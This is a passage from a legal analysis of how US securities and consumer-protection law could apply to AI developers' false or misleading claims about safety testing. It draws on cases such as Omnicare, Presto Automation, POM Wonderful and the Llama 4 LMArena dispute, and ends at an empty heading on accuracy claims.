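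A regulator would need good evidence of that state of mind, such as an email in which executives agree to release the model whatever the test shows. If the developer decides in June not to keep the promise but repeats it to customers in July, the July statement misrepresents its plans. Some promises also include claims about the present. For example, "Our rules require the safety team to approve every release" is false when made if no such rule exists.

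Many promises, such as the one to seek outside input only "as deemed appropriate", are too loose to break.

Slogans are usually puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. *Singh* concerned Cigna, which had bought a Medicare insurer. Cigna's annual report for 2013 mentioned "policies and procedures" for complying with the rules, and both that report and the next said Cigna expected to keep spending "significant resources" on compliance. Its code of ethics praised integrity. Between April 2014 and December 2015, regulators sent Cigna more than 75 notices about violations, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cabranes called the code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery. He thought the annual reports were also too generic and tentative for investors to read them as a claim that Cigna was obeying the law.

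He contrasted this with an earlier case against Jinkosolar, a solar company that had described its pollution equipment, its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day and its record of no penalties. The same appeals court had found that description detailed enough to support a claim. A developer's statement that "we have established processes for evaluating risk" seems closer to Cigna's statements, while a statement that a named team tests every model for biological risks and that none has failed seems closer to Jinkosolar's.

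*Singh* doesn't protect every statement in a corporate code. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a later decision in which another judge refused to dismiss claims about what Signet Jewelers' codes of conduct and ethics said about harassment. Pomerantz is a law firm that represents investors, so it has a reason to play down *Singh*, but the decision shows that judges look at what a particular code promises. Unfortunately, this means a developer takes little legal risk with a vague reassurance such as "Safety comes first," which promises nothing in particular, and more risk when it tells people something useful.

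### One sentence and five sets of facts

Suppose a system card includes the sentence "outside experts tested the model for biological-weapons assistance and found no significant uplift". Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone, compared with what they could do without it. Most of this sentence is factual, but "significant" involves some judgement. Assume the card contains nothing else about the testing, and the regulator can prove whatever state of mind the law requires.

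If the experts tested an earlier version, the regulator has a strong case, because readers will assume that "the model" means the one they can use. The developer could reply that the two versions were almost the same. A court might find the error immaterial if the developer's engineers had only fixed a formatting bug since the test, but the defence would be weak if they had spent another month training the model on scientific papers.

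If the experts ran two of ten planned tests, the sentence is literally true, and the outcome depends on what they skipped. If the other eight were duplicates, the omission may not matter. But if the two tests covered textbook questions and the other eight covered the practical work of growing and spreading a pathogen, a reader would get the wrong idea of what the experts had checked. The regulator's case would be even stronger if the experts ran all ten tests and the developer reported only the two with good results. However, a developer doesn't have to run the best possible study. One court said, in a passage quoted in a later appeals decision, that securities law doesn't require companies to report only "optimal studies", even if scientists could agree on what is optimal.

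If the experts had only three days, the sentence alone is probably not punishable, because it doesn't say how long the testing lasted and three days still counts as testing. Under *Omnicare*, courts should also consider the customs of the industry. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get little time, so an investor who knows the industry might not expect more. A bad custom can therefore make a statement less misleading. A hospital that buys the model may not know about the custom, and would then have a better argument that the sentence misled it. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the developer had called the testing "extensive", or if the experts had warned that three days was too short to reach a conclusion.

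Weak prompting is a closer case. Suppose the experts typed simple questions, gave up whenever the model refused, and found no uplift. They would have learned little about what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so a reader who takes the sentence as a claim about what the model *can* do has been misled. The developer would answer that experts disagree about how hard testers should push, and a court may not want to settle that dispute. That answer would fail if the developer's own staff had already got dangerous instructions out of the model with better prompts, because the developer would then have known that the result depended on weak prompting. The answer would also be weaker if the developer's safety framework promised more thorough prompting and the card implied that testers had followed the framework.

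The regulator also has a good case when the result is inconclusive, though the sentence may be technically correct. Suppose the experts gave 20 amateurs the model and 20 others only the internet, and set them a harmless task that resembled part of making a weapon. Six people succeeded with the model and three without it. This difference isn't statistically significant, since it could easily be due to chance. But the success rate was twice as high with the model, at 30% compared with 15%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −10 to +40 percentage points, so the results are consistent both with the model making no difference and with it helping a great deal.

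A statistician might accept "no significant uplift" as a description of this result, but most other people would take it to mean that the experts had looked for uplift and found little or none. If the experts' report said "inconclusive" and the developer changed it to "no significant uplift", the regulator could argue that the developer had misreported the experts' findings. In consumer-protection cases, the regulator could also ask whether the developer had enough evidence for the claim at the time.

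The developer could avoid nearly all of this risk by writing that outside experts spent three days testing an earlier version with simple prompts, ran two of ten planned tests, and couldn't tell whether the model gave any uplift. The developer might still prefer the shorter sentence because it is a much better advertisement.

### The Llama 4 dispute

A dispute in April 2025 involved several of these problems, although it concerned performance rather than safety. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. After Meta released its Llama 4 models, users questioned how one of them had scored so well. LMArena replied that Meta had submitted a version customized "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (statement republished in Willison 2025).

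Meta had partly disclosed the difference. In an announcement that Willison also reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had no specific rule against customized versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta didn't say that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. When asked, it replied that it experimented with many versions.

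The two versions differed substantially. In more than 2,000 comparisons published by LMArena, the customized model tended to write longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the ordinary version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, and quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place.

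Meta's claim looks like a borderline half-truth. The score of 1417 was apparently accurate for the customized version, and careful readers could tell from the phrase "experimental chat version" that something was different. But the score appeared in a sentence praising Maverick's value for money, so a reader could easily have concluded that the released model would perform about as well. A court would have to decide whether the word "experimental" was enough to prevent that conclusion.

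Materiality would also be difficult to prove. A software company choosing a model might well care about a famous ranking, but it could download Llama 4 for free and try it. An investor in Meta would have less reason to care, since the company makes most of its money from advertising.

Selection may also have inflated the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested on LMArena before the release, and finds that a few companies could test many versions and withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 equally good models get scores that differ only by normally distributed chance errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. The developer can then report that score accurately without mentioning the other 26.

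The same methods would work on a safety evaluation. A developer could submit a version that refuses almost everything and release one that is more helpful, or repeat a noisy test until the model gets a reassuring score. Few hospitals or pension funds can test a model for help with weapons, so they would have a harder time checking and would depend more on what the developer wrote.

### The free-speech objection

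A developer could object that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a system card as scientific research. American law protects commercial speech less than most other speech, and governments may ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether a court would treat the card as an advertisement or as science.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) supports treating at least some of a company's statements about AI safety testing as commercial speech. After news reports criticized conditions in the Asian factories that made Nike's shoes, the company publicly defended itself. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that some of its statements were false. FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky* recounts that a lower court thought Nike was taking part in a public debate. The California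 Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three. It held that the messages were commercial speech because a business had aimed them at its customers and had made factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. It added that Nike was in a position to check such facts.

A developer can check even more easily how it tested its own model. It knows which version the experts received and how many of the planned tests they ran. If it publishes an account of this partly to win customers, and the account is false, *Kasky* would give it little protection.

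But *Kasky* is a close decision from one state. *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* describes the *Kasky* test as a departure from established federal tests. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. A developer could also argue that its card is aimed more at researchers and governments than at customers.

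Its best authority would be a lawsuit over Infasurf and Curosurf, rival drugs for a lung condition in premature babies. The maker of Curosurf sponsored a study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, which reported that babies treated with Infasurf were 49.6% more likely to die. ONY, which made Infasurf, sued for false advertising. It alleged that the authors had deliberately left out data on how long babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the Curosurf babies had a better chance of surviving to begin with.

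In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected ONY's suit over a scientific article. Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the court, accepted that scientific conclusions are in principle true or false, but thought the law should treat them more like opinions when the question is unsettled, because other scientists can judge them better than a court can. The decision protected the article's authors from claims under both New York's consumer-protection statute and federal advertising law. It also protected the companies that promoted the article, since ONY hadn't alleged that they misstated its conclusions.

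This could cover a lot of AI safety research. Experts disagree about how to measure uplift and how much of it is dangerous, so a developer that fully described its tests and concluded "we found no significant uplift" would have a good defence. But Lynch limited the protection to conclusions drawn from genuine data and accurately described methods. He noted that even expert readers would struggle to detect falsified data, and suggested that the protection might not extend to a company that distorted a study's findings in its promotional material. A false claim about which version the experts tested would also fall outside the protection, because it misdescribes the method.

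*Eastman v. PlastiPure* limits the defence further. Eastman made a plastic called Tritan. PlastiPure, a competitor, distributed a sales brochure with a chart claiming that products made with Tritan released chemicals that act like estrogen. A jury found the brochure's claims false. PlastiPure relied on *ONY*, arguing that scientists still disagreed. Judge Elrod replied that an advertisement isn't immune just because it deals with a scientific controversy. The brochure was aimed at customers rather than scientists, and it didn't describe its data and methods as a full study would. PlastiPure could continue its research and publish the results, but it couldn't use the claims to sell plastic.

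A system card falls between the brochure and the journal article. A detailed card may describe its methods as fully as an article does, but the developer publishes it alongside a product it wants to sell, usually without peer review. A court would probably consider each passage separately. It might protect a conclusion in a long technical section but let a regulator punish the same conclusion on a sales page that omits the methods. *ONY* would do little to protect any of the five versions of the invented sentence about outside experts, because none describes the testing in a way that would let other scientists judge whether the experts were right.

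## Securities law: false statements to investors

AI developers need a lot of money from investors, and federal securities law covers what they say to get it. If a developer tells a pension fund that outside experts tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and no such test took place, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case as soon as it finds out, even if the developer isn't listed on a stock exchange. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or, under some provisions, that anyone meant to deceive.

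### Intent, carelessness and loss

The main provisions require different states of mind, and investors can use only some of them.

| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Who mainly uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with buying or selling any security | Scienter | The SEC and investors |
| Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act | A scheme to defraud when offering or selling securities | Scienter | The SEC |
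| Section 17(a)(2) | Getting money or property through a false statement or half-truth when offering or selling securities | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 17(a)(3) | A practice that works as a fraud on the buyer | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 206(1) of the Advisers Act | An investment adviser's scheme to defraud clients | Scienter | The SEC |
| Section 206(2) and (4) of the Advisers Act | An investment adviser's misleading conduct | Negligence | The SEC |
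| Section 11 of the Securities Act | False statements and omissions in a registration statement | None for the company; most other defendants can escape by proving they took reasonable care | Investors |

*Aaron v. SEC* (1980) established the split between scienter and negligence in Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a). Salesmen at a brokerage had told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, was about to sell a new small car. Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer told Peter Aaron, who supervised the salesmen, that the company had no such plan, and Aaron failed to stop them. The Supreme Court based its decision on the wording of each provision. Words such as "defraud" and "deceptive device" imply intent, so the SEC must prove scienter where the statute uses them. Section 17(a)(2) prohibits obtaining money or property by means of an untrue statement, and its wording does not require scienter.

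Liability for negligence could matter a lot for claims about safety tests, because several people usually handle a result before an investor sees it, and all of them may believe it is accurate. Even then, the SEC could argue under Section 17(a)(2) that a careful developer would have checked which version of the model the testers used.

Section 17(a)(2) applies only if somebody obtained money or property by means of the false statement. If a developer publishes a false statement about its safety testing in March and sells no securities until the following year, the SEC may struggle to connect the sale to the statement. Rule 10b-5 also covers trading between other people, so it would fit better if the developer's shares were already on the market. But the SEC would then have to prove scienter.

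Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to prove more than the SEC does. *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) lists what they need: a material misstatement, scienter, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, an economic loss, and proof that the misstatement caused the loss. The investors in that case said that Dura had misled them about whether regulators were likely to approve its asthma spray device. They argued that paying an inflated price for the shares was itself a loss. The Supreme Court disagreed, because at the time of purchase each investor owned a share worth that same inflated price. Shareholders therefore have no claim while the market doesn't know that a reported test result is false.

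Unlike private plaintiffs, the SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. Those requirements come from the older law on private suits for deceit, and the 1995 statute that codified loss causation applies only to private actions.

The same statute requires investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. This is a serious obstacle when most of the evidence about a test is inside the company. Mondaq (2026) describes two suits over claims about AI that failed at this stage. Shares in Tempus, a medical technology company, fell about 19% after a short seller attacked its accounts and its AI, but the lead plaintiff dropped the case because they didn't have enough information to meet the standard. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, lost about 21% of its value in a day, but a court dismissed the suit. The SEC, by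 contrast, can demand documents and testimony before it sues.

### Private companies and public offerings

Shares in private companies are securities, and so are many of the contracts that start-ups use to raise money. Theranos, a blood-testing company, was private when it raised more than $700 million by claiming, according to the SEC, that its device could run many different tests on a few drops of blood. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* recounts the SEC's allegations that the device could run only a few tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines.

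OpenAI was reportedly still raising money privately in November 2026, so Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) applied to what it told those investors. Large investors can ask a private developer for its test results and hire people to check them. But outsiders normally don't see what investors are told, so a false statement in a confidential presentation may be harder to catch than one in a public system card.

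Section 11 applies to the registration statement that a company must file to sell shares to the public. A buyer suing the company under it doesn't have to prove scienter or even negligence, and usually doesn't have to prove reliance. She needs to show that the registration statement contained a material error or left out something it had to include. If she paid $80 in the offering and the shares are worth $60 when she sues, she can claim up to $20 a share. The company can reduce that amount by proving that something other than the error or omission caused part of the fall.

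Directors, underwriters and certain experts can also be liable, though they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. An outside evaluator that agreed to be named in a developer's registration statement as the expert behind a safety claim could be liable for that claim. This might make evaluators more careful or make them refuse to be named.

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed the document publicly, that the registration wasn't yet in effect, and that it planned to list on Nasdaq as "ANT". It amended the filing on 2 November. Later that month, Protos' *LIVE* covered what it described as the day of the offering, with an expected price of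 $83 a share and a valuation above $1 trillion.

SEC staff can question a registration statement before it takes effect, and they sometimes ask a company to substantiate its business claims. They could therefore ask for evidence of a safety test before the public buys any shares. This check would be useful if the staff knew what to ask for, but they usually review accounts and disclosures.

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The first warns that Anthropic's models have already acted in ways nobody intended, sometimes harmfully, and could do so again. Disclosing that this has already happened gives the company some protection, because investors often sue when a company describes a past event as only a possibility. Putting this risk first would also make it awkward for Anthropic to argue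 that safety tests don't matter to investors.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". Investors would have trouble winning a lawsuit over emphasis alone, because the prospectus does include a warning and how dangerous the technology will become is largely a matter of opinion. They would have a better case if the prospectus misstated the facts about a particular test.

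A developer can avoid much of this liability by keeping its tests out of the prospectus. Section 11 doesn't cover a false sentence in a system card unless the registration statement repeats or incorporates it. Promises are riskier in an initial public offering than later because Congress excluded these offerings from a statutory protection for forecasts and plans. Listed companies can often use that protection when investors sue them, as long as they add meaningful warnings.

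### What the SEC has punished so far

The SEC's AI-washing cases show how it treats false technical claims. None concerned a test for dangerous abilities, but several depended on questions that a case about safety testing would also raise, such as who did the work and what a percentage measured.

The SEC's first two settlements over false claims about AI use were with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions in March 2024. Toronto-based Delphia told clients that it put their "collective data to work to make our artificial intelligence smarter". According to Thomson Reuters' *AI washing enforcement*, Delphia collected some client data intermittently between 2019 and 2023 but never used it in its investing algorithms. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it recruited biologists for a bioweapons test of its model, never ran the test, and described the biologists in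 its system card.

Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. Global Predictions paid $175,000 and Delphia, another investment adviser, paid $225,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC used Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, under which it can win by proving negligence (WilmerHale, *SEC Brings Two More AI Washing Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers*, 2024). That section wouldn't apply to most AI developers, since they don't give investment advice.

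Presto Automation is a closer comparison. It sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order with the first version of Presto's own software, and about 70% with a later version. Most people would take the reported rates to mean that the software handled at least 95% of orders by itself.

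A system card could mislead investors in the same way, deliberately or by mistake. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with weapons, but the model itself refused only 60% and a separate filter blocked the other 39%. The figure might fairly describe the product as customers use it, but it would be very misleading to an investor who thought the model was safe without the filter, especially if other companies could get access to an unfiltered version.

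In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was giving investors the figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Although executives knew of the problem, the SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence. To show that the claim was material, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had misunderstood the rates and would have considered the truth important in rating the shares. In a case about safety testing, it would probably want a similar witness, such as a fund manager who had asked about the tests before investing.

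For part of the period, Presto used another company's software and reported performance figures that the supplier provided. The SEC faulted Presto for failing to disclose that it hadn't verified them. It also found that Presto had no adequate basis for claiming that the supplier's software eliminated human order taking, because Presto didn't understand in enough detail how the software worked. A developer that repeats an outside evaluator's conclusion without reading the full report could have the same problem.

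The SEC also found that no one at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Listed companies must have procedures for getting important information to the people who prepare their filings. If a listed AI developer had no way for its safety team to tell the lawyers about a failed test, the SEC could treat that as a violation in itself.

The investigation changed Presto's disclosures before the SEC imposed any sanction. Presto explained the role of its human workers in filings between October and December 2023, after learning that the SEC was looking into its claims. In January 2025, the SEC issued an order that only barred Presto from breaking the law again. It imposed no fine, citing the company's "current financial condition" and its cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Nasdaq had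 already delisted Presto's shares. A company can therefore be unable to pay even a fine for a false statement, which is far smaller than the sums owed after a catastrophe.

The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help. Federal prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", that contractors in the Philippines placed orders by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC sued under Rule 10b-5 as well as Section 17(a) because it says he knew the truth. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal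 charges, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement. It was still at an early stage in mid-2026. The settlements mostly leave open how far the law extends, because the companies admitted nothing and no judge had to decide a disputed claim. A verdict on whether Nate lied about its automation rate would help with simple factual claims but be of little use for judging a badly run test.

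The closest case to an invented test result is that of Kubient, an advertising company. It told investors in its initial public offering that its AI software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The criminal case also involved accounting fraud, so the sentence doesn't show what the penalty would be for a false test result alone.

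### The pace in 2026

The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that the SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then brought three in August and September. Two concerned alleged scams in which the AI trading platform or trading bots didn't exist. One supposed platform advertised signals with 98% accuracy.

The other case was against GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI models, and its founder, Archil Cheishvili. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), they raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, mostly members of the public. In a chart for investors, the company forecast revenue of $250 million by 2024, but it took in about $40,000 that year. The company also claimed to have "over 25 partnerships", which were non-binding memoranda, and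 a waiting list that the SEC says didn't exist.

The SEC accused GenesisAI only of negligence. The company had attached a note to its chart saying that it couldn't guarantee the forecast, but the SEC argued that the company still needed a reasonable basis for the numbers. An AI developer might predict that its safeguards will stop nearly all misuse, and add that no safeguard is perfect. If it had never tested the safeguards, the disclaimer might not help much.

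On 30 October, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that his main concern was "accurate disclosures" and that where companies fell short, "enforcement will be present" (quoted by The National Law Review (2026)). He spoke after a fall in technology shares had wiped out more than $1 trillion of market value. For the law firm commentary that reported his remarks, the main question was whether companies' huge spending on AI would ever pay off. A false claim about a safety test would be an inaccurate disclosure of the general kind he described, but there is little sign that the SEC is looking for such claims.

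### SolarWinds and Boeing

Two older cases involved statements about safety or security rather than how advanced a product was. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, published a "Security Statement" on its website describing practices including its password rules and limits on employees' access. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates.

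The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in 2023. It alleged that the company broke the password rules it advertised and gave many employees far more access than they needed. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement on SolarWinds' website to continue. The company had written the statement for customers, but Engelmayer held that it could also mislead investors, because they could read it too. The same reasoning could apply to system cards, which developers also publish online and don't address to shareholders.

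The judge distinguished specific factual claims from general praise, much as other courts do. He found the praise of SolarWinds' security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts too vague to punish, but let the SEC pursue its case over the company's specific statements about passwords and access. He also rejected a claim that SolarWinds lacked proper disclosure procedures. Unlike Presto, which had hardly any system, SolarWinds had a reasonable one, and the SEC's complaint mainly showed that staff had made mistakes in using it.

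The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without having proved the remaining claims, and it cannot sue again over the same conduct. It said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases. Engelmayer's ruling is still a useful precedent for a regulator, but it comes from a single trial judge who had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. A developer could also reasonably conclude that a future SEC might not bring such a case.

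Boeing's settlement was directly about whether a product could kill people. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. The next month, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing had already decided internally that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue and was planning to change it. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said afterward that there had been no gaps in how the company got the software certified, although Boeing had found evidence to the contrary.

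In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million to settle SEC charges of negligence, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC didn't have to show that the false assurances about the 737 MAX had caused either crash or that any investor had lost money.

The November 2018 press release came about four months before the second crash. If the SEC had learned then what Boeing's engineers had concluded, it could have opened a case before that crash. It probably could not have finished one in time, since these investigations often take years. But an investigation alone might have pushed Boeing to correct its statements quickly, as Presto did within months of learning about one, and the correction might have led regulators or airlines to ground the plane.

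SolarWinds and Boeing came to the SEC's attention through disasters. The SEC could legally have acted earlier, but it had no particular reason to examine SolarWinds' passwords before the hack. It brought cases against Delphia, Presto and GenesisAI without a disaster, but those companies were small and their products endangered nobody's life. The SEC has not yet punished a large company for a false safety claim before something went badly wrong. Whistleblower awards may help it hear about such claims sooner.

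### Juries and disgorgement

The SEC used to be able to seek fines for securities fraud before its own administrative judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC must now bring contested cases of this kind in federal court. It can still settle with a company that agrees to an administrative order, as Presto did.

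A jury should be able to decide whether a test took place, but it would find it harder to decide whether testers had prompted a model strongly enough if well-qualified experts disagreed. The SEC may prefer to settle such a case cheaply or not pursue it. A trial is also risky for the developer, because jurors who hear that it lied about a weapons test may have little sympathy for its statistical arguments.

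Disgorgement became easier for the SEC to obtain this year because *Sripetch v. SEC* held that the agency does not have to prove that investors lost money. Cadigan and colleagues explain that Justice Neil Gorsuch based the decision on traditional principles of equity, the body of law from which disgorgement comes.

*Sripetch* left important questions open. The earlier decision in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) limited disgorgement to a wrongdoer's net profits and said that the money should generally go to victims. Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement* notes that the justices didn't decide whether a later statute frees the SEC from having to direct the money to victims, or what happens when returning it to investors isn't feasible. Justice Clarence Thomas argued separately that Congress may have turned disgorgement into the kind of remedy that requires a jury. If the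 Court agrees, *Jarkesy* would extend to disgorgement.

The SEC would also have to work out how much a developer gained from a false statement about a test. Suppose a developer raises $10 billion after publishing a system card with one false test result. Most of the investors probably cared more about its revenue and its engineers, and would have invested anyway. A court is unlikely to treat the whole $10 billion as profit from the false statement. It might look at how much less the investors would have paid if they had known the real result, which would be difficult to estimate for a private company whose shares rarely trade.

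Settlements can be small compared with the money a company raised. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million, but in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), Cheishvili agreed to disgorge only $50,000, plus interest and a $50,000 penalty. The disgorgement was close to the roughly $51,000 he had made by selling some of his own shares. By the time of the settlement, the company had stopped developing its products.

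### People who own no shares

The Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that only people who bought or sold securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, so most victims of an engineered disease couldn't sue under it. The SEC can act without an investor complaint, but it too has to show that the statement mattered to investors.

This requirement partly brings back the problem of limited assets. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so they have no financial reason to care how far a catastrophe exceeds what the company owns. In the earlier example, the developer with $10 billion saved $20 million by skipping the test and increased its expected damages by only $5 million. An investor who cared only about money, and ignored the chance of getting caught, would have approved of skipping the test.

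The developer's lawyers could therefore argue that the missing test was immaterial. For uncertain events, courts weigh an event's likelihood against its effect on the company, and an extra expected loss of $5 million is 0.05% of this developer's assets. The SEC would do better to argue that investors cared about more likely consequences of skipping the test. A government might block the model, a big customer might cancel its contract, or the managers who lied about the test might also be lying about the accounts. These arguments seem strong enough to show materiality for a major model at a company that depends on its reputation for safety.

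The statement must also have some connection with securities. If a developer tells only a government agency, in confidence, that a model passed its tests, that connection may be missing because investors may never hear the claim. A hospital that bought the model because of a false test result would need to rely on a different law, because it bought software, not shares.

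## Consumer-protection law: false statements to customers

The main federal law against deceiving customers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Act gives customers no right to sue, so a hospital that bought a model because of a false test result would have to complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might not act. The states have similar laws, and a group of them has sued OpenAI under theirs.

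### What counts as deceptive

The FTC set out its approach to deception in a 1983 policy statement, which courts have broadly followed. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. If a company mistakenly includes an old test result in a system card and careful checks miss it, the SEC would probably have no case under Rule 10b-5 or Section 17(a), but the FTC could still have one.

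The FTC doesn't have to find an injured customer either. The 1983 statement treats materiality and injury as two names for the same thing, because people who would have chosen differently if they had known the truth are already worse off. A hospital that paid for a model it would otherwise have rejected is injured in this sense, even if the model never makes a mistake.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims that involve health or safety. If a developer falsely wrote that outside experts had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, the developer would have to show that the claim didn't matter to its customers. This presumption makes the FTC's job easier than the SEC's. But older safety cases mostly concerned dangers to the buyer, such as a harmful medicine, so a developer could argue that the presumption shouldn't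 extend to a danger that falls almost entirely on people other than the buyer.

The FTC considers how a claim's audience is likely to understand it. For example, it judges an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. A claim aimed at the general public can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people. The phrase "no significant uplift" might therefore be acceptable in a paper for statisticians but deceptive on a sales page for hospital managers.

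### Evidence before the claim

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. The FTC can win by proving that the claim was false, or that the company didn't have enough evidence for it (called "substantiation"), even if the claim later turns out to be true.

It is much easier for the FTC to prove that a developer had no basis for a safety claim than to prove that the claim is false. To prove that a model does give amateurs useful help with biological weapons, the FTC would need biologists, volunteers, a version of the model without safeguards and several months. To prove that the developer had no basis for denying it, the FTC can demand the developer's test records. If they contain one afternoon of typed questions, an expert can explain why that isn't enough. A developer with no basis for its claim would have broken the law even if the claim were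 true, whereas under *Omnicare* an insincere opinion that happens to be right does not create liability under Section 11.

How much evidence a company needs to support a claim depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The possible harm from a dangerous model would justify demanding strong evidence, but experts don't agree on how to test for that harm. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

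A company that writes "tests show" in an advertisement takes on a heavier burden, because it must have tests that show what it claims. The best-known recent decision on this is *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), about a pomegranate juice company that had spent more than $35 million on medical research. Its advertisements claimed that studies showed the juice could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one of these studies, arterial plaque fell by 30% in patients who drank the juice for a year, but there were only ten of them. A later trial with 289 people found no significant difference by the end. POM kept citing the small study without mentioning the larger one.

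A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertisements were deceptive. Judge Sri Srinivasan explained that a company needs a reasonable basis for saying that its product works. If it says that science has established this, it needs the evidence that scientists in the field would require. If it refers to a particular kind or amount of evidence, it must have that evidence. POM argued that the First Amendment protected its side of a scientific debate, but the court replied that the Constitution doesn't protect deceptive advertising. The court did limit how much evidence the FTC could demand for future claims about a disease, rejecting a requirement of two clinical trials and accepting a requirement of one.

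An AI developer could easily repeat POM's mistake. It might publish a reassuring result from a small test, then get a worrying result from a larger one and leave the first result on its website.

Requiring substantiation also makes the inconclusive experiment described earlier, with 20 amateurs in each group, easier to judge. Lawyers could argue over whether "no significant uplift" falsely described its result, but an experiment whose results are consistent with a 40-percentage-point increase can't support a claim that the model gives little help. Even if 15% of each group had succeeded, the developer would have needed about 100 people per group to rule out an increase of more than ten percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level.

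### Claims about accuracy and testing

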